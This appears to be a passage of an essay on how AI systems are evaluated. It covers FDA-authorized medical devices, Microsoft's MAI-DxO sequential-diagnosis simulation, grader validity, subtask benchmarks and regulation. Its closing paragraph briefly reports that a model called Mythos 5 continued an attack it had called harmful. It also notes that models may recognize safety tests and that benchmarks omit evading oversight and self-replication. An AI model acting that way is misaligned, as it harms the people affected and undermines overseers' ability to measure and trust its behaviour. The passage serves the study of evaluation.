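*FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

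### Microsoft's simulated patients

An interactive simulation can test much more than an exam question without involving patients. Examples include closed-loop driving tests and, more recently in medicine, Microsoft's evaluation of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. Most medical AI examines all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) criticizes most tests of language models in medicine for presenting information all at once, when real clinical decisions develop over time.

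Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the design in an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations:

1. The system, or a doctor, receives a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It can ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis.
3. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for. If the published case lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was unnecessary.
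4. Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would stay largely the same.
5. The benchmark adds up the estimated price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit.

MAI-DxO makes a single language model play five doctors. One looks for evidence against the favored diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without this set-up, OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795. An exam question would have had to mention the hand sanitizer, so it could not have tested whether a model would ask about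 it.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of the *Science* study. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, while physicians diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

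These results are impressive, but how impressive depends on the comparison. In the earlier version, physicians could not look anything up and got 20% right, so the system appeared about four times as accurate. It is 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with references. All the physicians in the earlier version were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and the *Science* study did not include specialist teams either.

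The simulation also leaves out errors that patients introduce. The Gatekeeper has the whole case file and answers in clinical language, whereas many participants in the British chatbot trial left out important symptoms. A real patient might have denied drinking hand sanitizer. The invented test results may also help the system because they are consistent with the rest of the case, while real scans often show harmless abnormalities that lead to further tests.

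None of the original 304 patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. The emergency cases are more typical, but an accuracy of 80% on them does not measure that rate. Because nobody treated a patient based on a diagnosis, the study cannot show whether patients would do better. The price of tests is also an incomplete measure of harm, because an inexpensive biopsy can still be painful or dangerous.

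The simulation took little money or physician time for what it tested. In the earlier version, running the model cost about $0.15 per case, and the 21 physicians spent roughly 150 hours in total. Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That study would test the system's conversations with real patients. A further trial, in which doctors act on the system's advice, would be needed to test whether it improves patients' health.

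### Simulators and graders that need testing

An interactive simulation often uses one model to play the customer or patient and another to grade the answers, and either can be wrong. Nori and colleagues had physicians check both. The physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the Judge on five, four of which the Judge had graded too strictly.

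Such checks are not standard for AI agents. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found that 26 of 55 publications on evaluating agents did not report how much graders agreed beyond chance. The sample was chosen to include known kinds of failure, so it cannot show how common this omission is across the field. Caban also cites other research in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark, and changing the model that played the customer moved success rates by up to nine percentage points.

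Caban proposes a formula for how such problems add up:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃,

where V₁ is the share of valid signal that survives flaws in the tasks, V₂ the share that survives the simulated users, and V₃ the share that survives grading. If the losses are 30%, 20% and 25%, then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, survives.

The formula is useful as a warning, but it gives poor estimates of how much signal survives because, like the insurer's 0.99^20, it assumes that the losses are independent. If the losses all affected the same tasks, 70% of the signal could survive, and if they all affected different tasks, only 25% would. Caban presents the formula as a rough conceptual bound and could not estimate V₃ for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. A developer will learn more by checking the tasks, the simulated users and the grader separately than by multiplying guessed values.

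Caban also proposes minimum levels of agreement between graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance: 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy a system. A fixed minimum can mislead when nearly all answers are correct, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement, and a few disagreements lower the score sharply. On a similar scale, the Judge's agreement with physicians was 0.87 for diagnoses made by people but only 0.70 for those made by MAI-DxO. Yet they agreed on 107 of the 112 diagnoses. Caban points out that high agreement can also mislead if every grader is reading the same unrealistic conversation.

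### The case for subtask benchmarks

The vendor of the claims software can run its field test on ten new versions overnight and keep the best, which it could not do with randomized trials. The field test also shows where to look for a fault. If wrongful refusals doubled, an end-to-end evaluation would reveal the increase, and the vendor might then use the field test to trace it to a date box on a redesigned form.

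Subtask tests are more useful for locating faults when their makers publish the result for every question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare an overall benchmark score to an exam average without the exam papers behind it. With results for each question, researchers can look for questions that strong models get wrong and weak models get right, because their answer keys may be wrong. A sudden change in a question's difficulty may mean it has leaked into training data.

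Benchmarks have also guided research well. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they have driven progress despite their faults. For example, a neural network's success on ImageNet in 2012 started the deep learning boom.

One reason may be that rankings can be much more stable than scores. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, scores fell but the models stayed in almost the same order. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, concludes that a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass". A research team mostly needs the compass, because it wants to know whether a change was an improvement. If the benchmark is wrong, the team loses some time and computing power. A hospital or a regulator needs something closer to a certificate,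 and if that is wrong, patients or the public are harmed.

This is a strong case for using subtask benchmarks in development and for drawing up a shortlist of products to buy, but a weaker one for choosing from that shortlist. The ImageNet result shows that models kept their ranking on new photographs of the same kind. Koyejo notes that the ranking may change if some developers train their models on material that resembles the test more than others do. The ranking on the subtask may also not hold for the decision. In METR's study of code changes, one model's test score improved while the share of its work that maintainers would merge hardly changed.

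*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) compares how much new models at the travel website Booking.com improved on offline scores, calculated from recorded data, with how much they changed a business result in randomized trials on customers. The correlation was −0.1 (90% confidence interval −0.45 to 0.27), so better scores did not reliably bring better results.

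A more accurate model may not increase bookings, for several reasons. The current model may already be good enough that more accuracy has no further value. The new model may predict a stand-in for the real goal, such as clicks instead of bookings. The two models may also treat most customers alike. If the new model changes what only 5% of customers see, and those customers book 10% more often, total bookings rise by only about 0.5%.

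Offline scores could still be useful despite the Booking.com result. The company probably didn't try out models that looked terrible offline, and leaving out the weakest candidates tends to shrink a correlation. The confidence interval also includes a modest positive correlation. Bernardi and colleagues treated the offline score as a health check, which seems the right role for it. It can exclude software that cannot read the forms with little effort, but a trial is needed to find out which of two programs that read them well leads to fewer wrongful refusals.

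### Trials that finish after the model is replaced

Trial results can arrive after the tested models are outdated, as happened in the British chatbot trial. R&D World describes a study of real emergency department cases in which OpenAI's o1 gave an exact or close diagnosis for 67% of patients at check-in. By the time the results came out, o1 was already an older model.

However, some of a trial's findings will still apply after the model is replaced. People will probably still leave out symptoms and fail to pick the right suggestion from a list, whichever chatbot they use. A developer who knows that most of the loss occurs after the right condition has come up in the chat can work on that step in the next version too.

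An organization can also use a trial to approve a process that includes rules for replacing the model. The insurer could switch to a new version if it does at least as well as the old one on every important field and type of form, and if a silent trial on recent claims shows no new kind of wrongful refusal. A change in what the software does, such as writing to customers itself, would require a new trial. Subtask tests are well suited to checking replacements because they are quick and detailed. They could still miss a change in behavior that nobody thought to test, so clerks should audit a random sample of claims after each replacement.

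Many trials can be quick. Booking.com, for example, routinely ran randomized trials. Trials take longer when the outcome is rare or delayed, such as death from sepsis or graduation from high school. Even when trials are slow, rapid model changes cannot explain most of the missing evidence on medical devices, because an authorized device usually changes far less often than a chatbot.

### Models with many uses

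General-purpose models are harder to evaluate this way because they have no single deployed decision. The same model may read claims, write software and advise patients, and its developer cannot run a trial for every use customers might think of.

The developer doesn't have to test the insurer's payment rule. The insurer sets that rule and knows what its errors cost, so it is in the best position to test it. The developer can help by publishing detailed subtask results, including the kinds of input on which the model fails. But a developer that sells its model for a particular purpose has chosen a decision to support and should test that decision itself. OpenAI did not have to anticipate every use of ChatGPT, but it built ChatGPT Health to answer questions about when to seek care, so it should test the product's advice on that decision.

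A small buyer, such as a clinic with two doctors, cannot review 1,197 files. It would have to rely on evidence from similar clinics or start with a use in which a person checks every decision where a mistake would be serious.

Koyejo considers the problem most serious for regulators. A company can try out a product and withdraw it, but a regulator often has to decide beforehand, using public and standardized evidence, while developers optimize for whatever test the rule specifies. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks as an indicator for classifying models by systemic risk. A benchmark supports that classification decision only if higher scores go with higher risk.

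Existing benchmarks may not cover these risks. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities relevant to the Act. Hallucination (made-up answers) accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while no question concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. Written questions would also be a poor test of such behavior, since Mythos 5 called an attack harmful but continued it. Simulated scenarios like those of the UK's AI Security Institute are a better starting point, but a regulator would also need to know how often models recognize them as tests.
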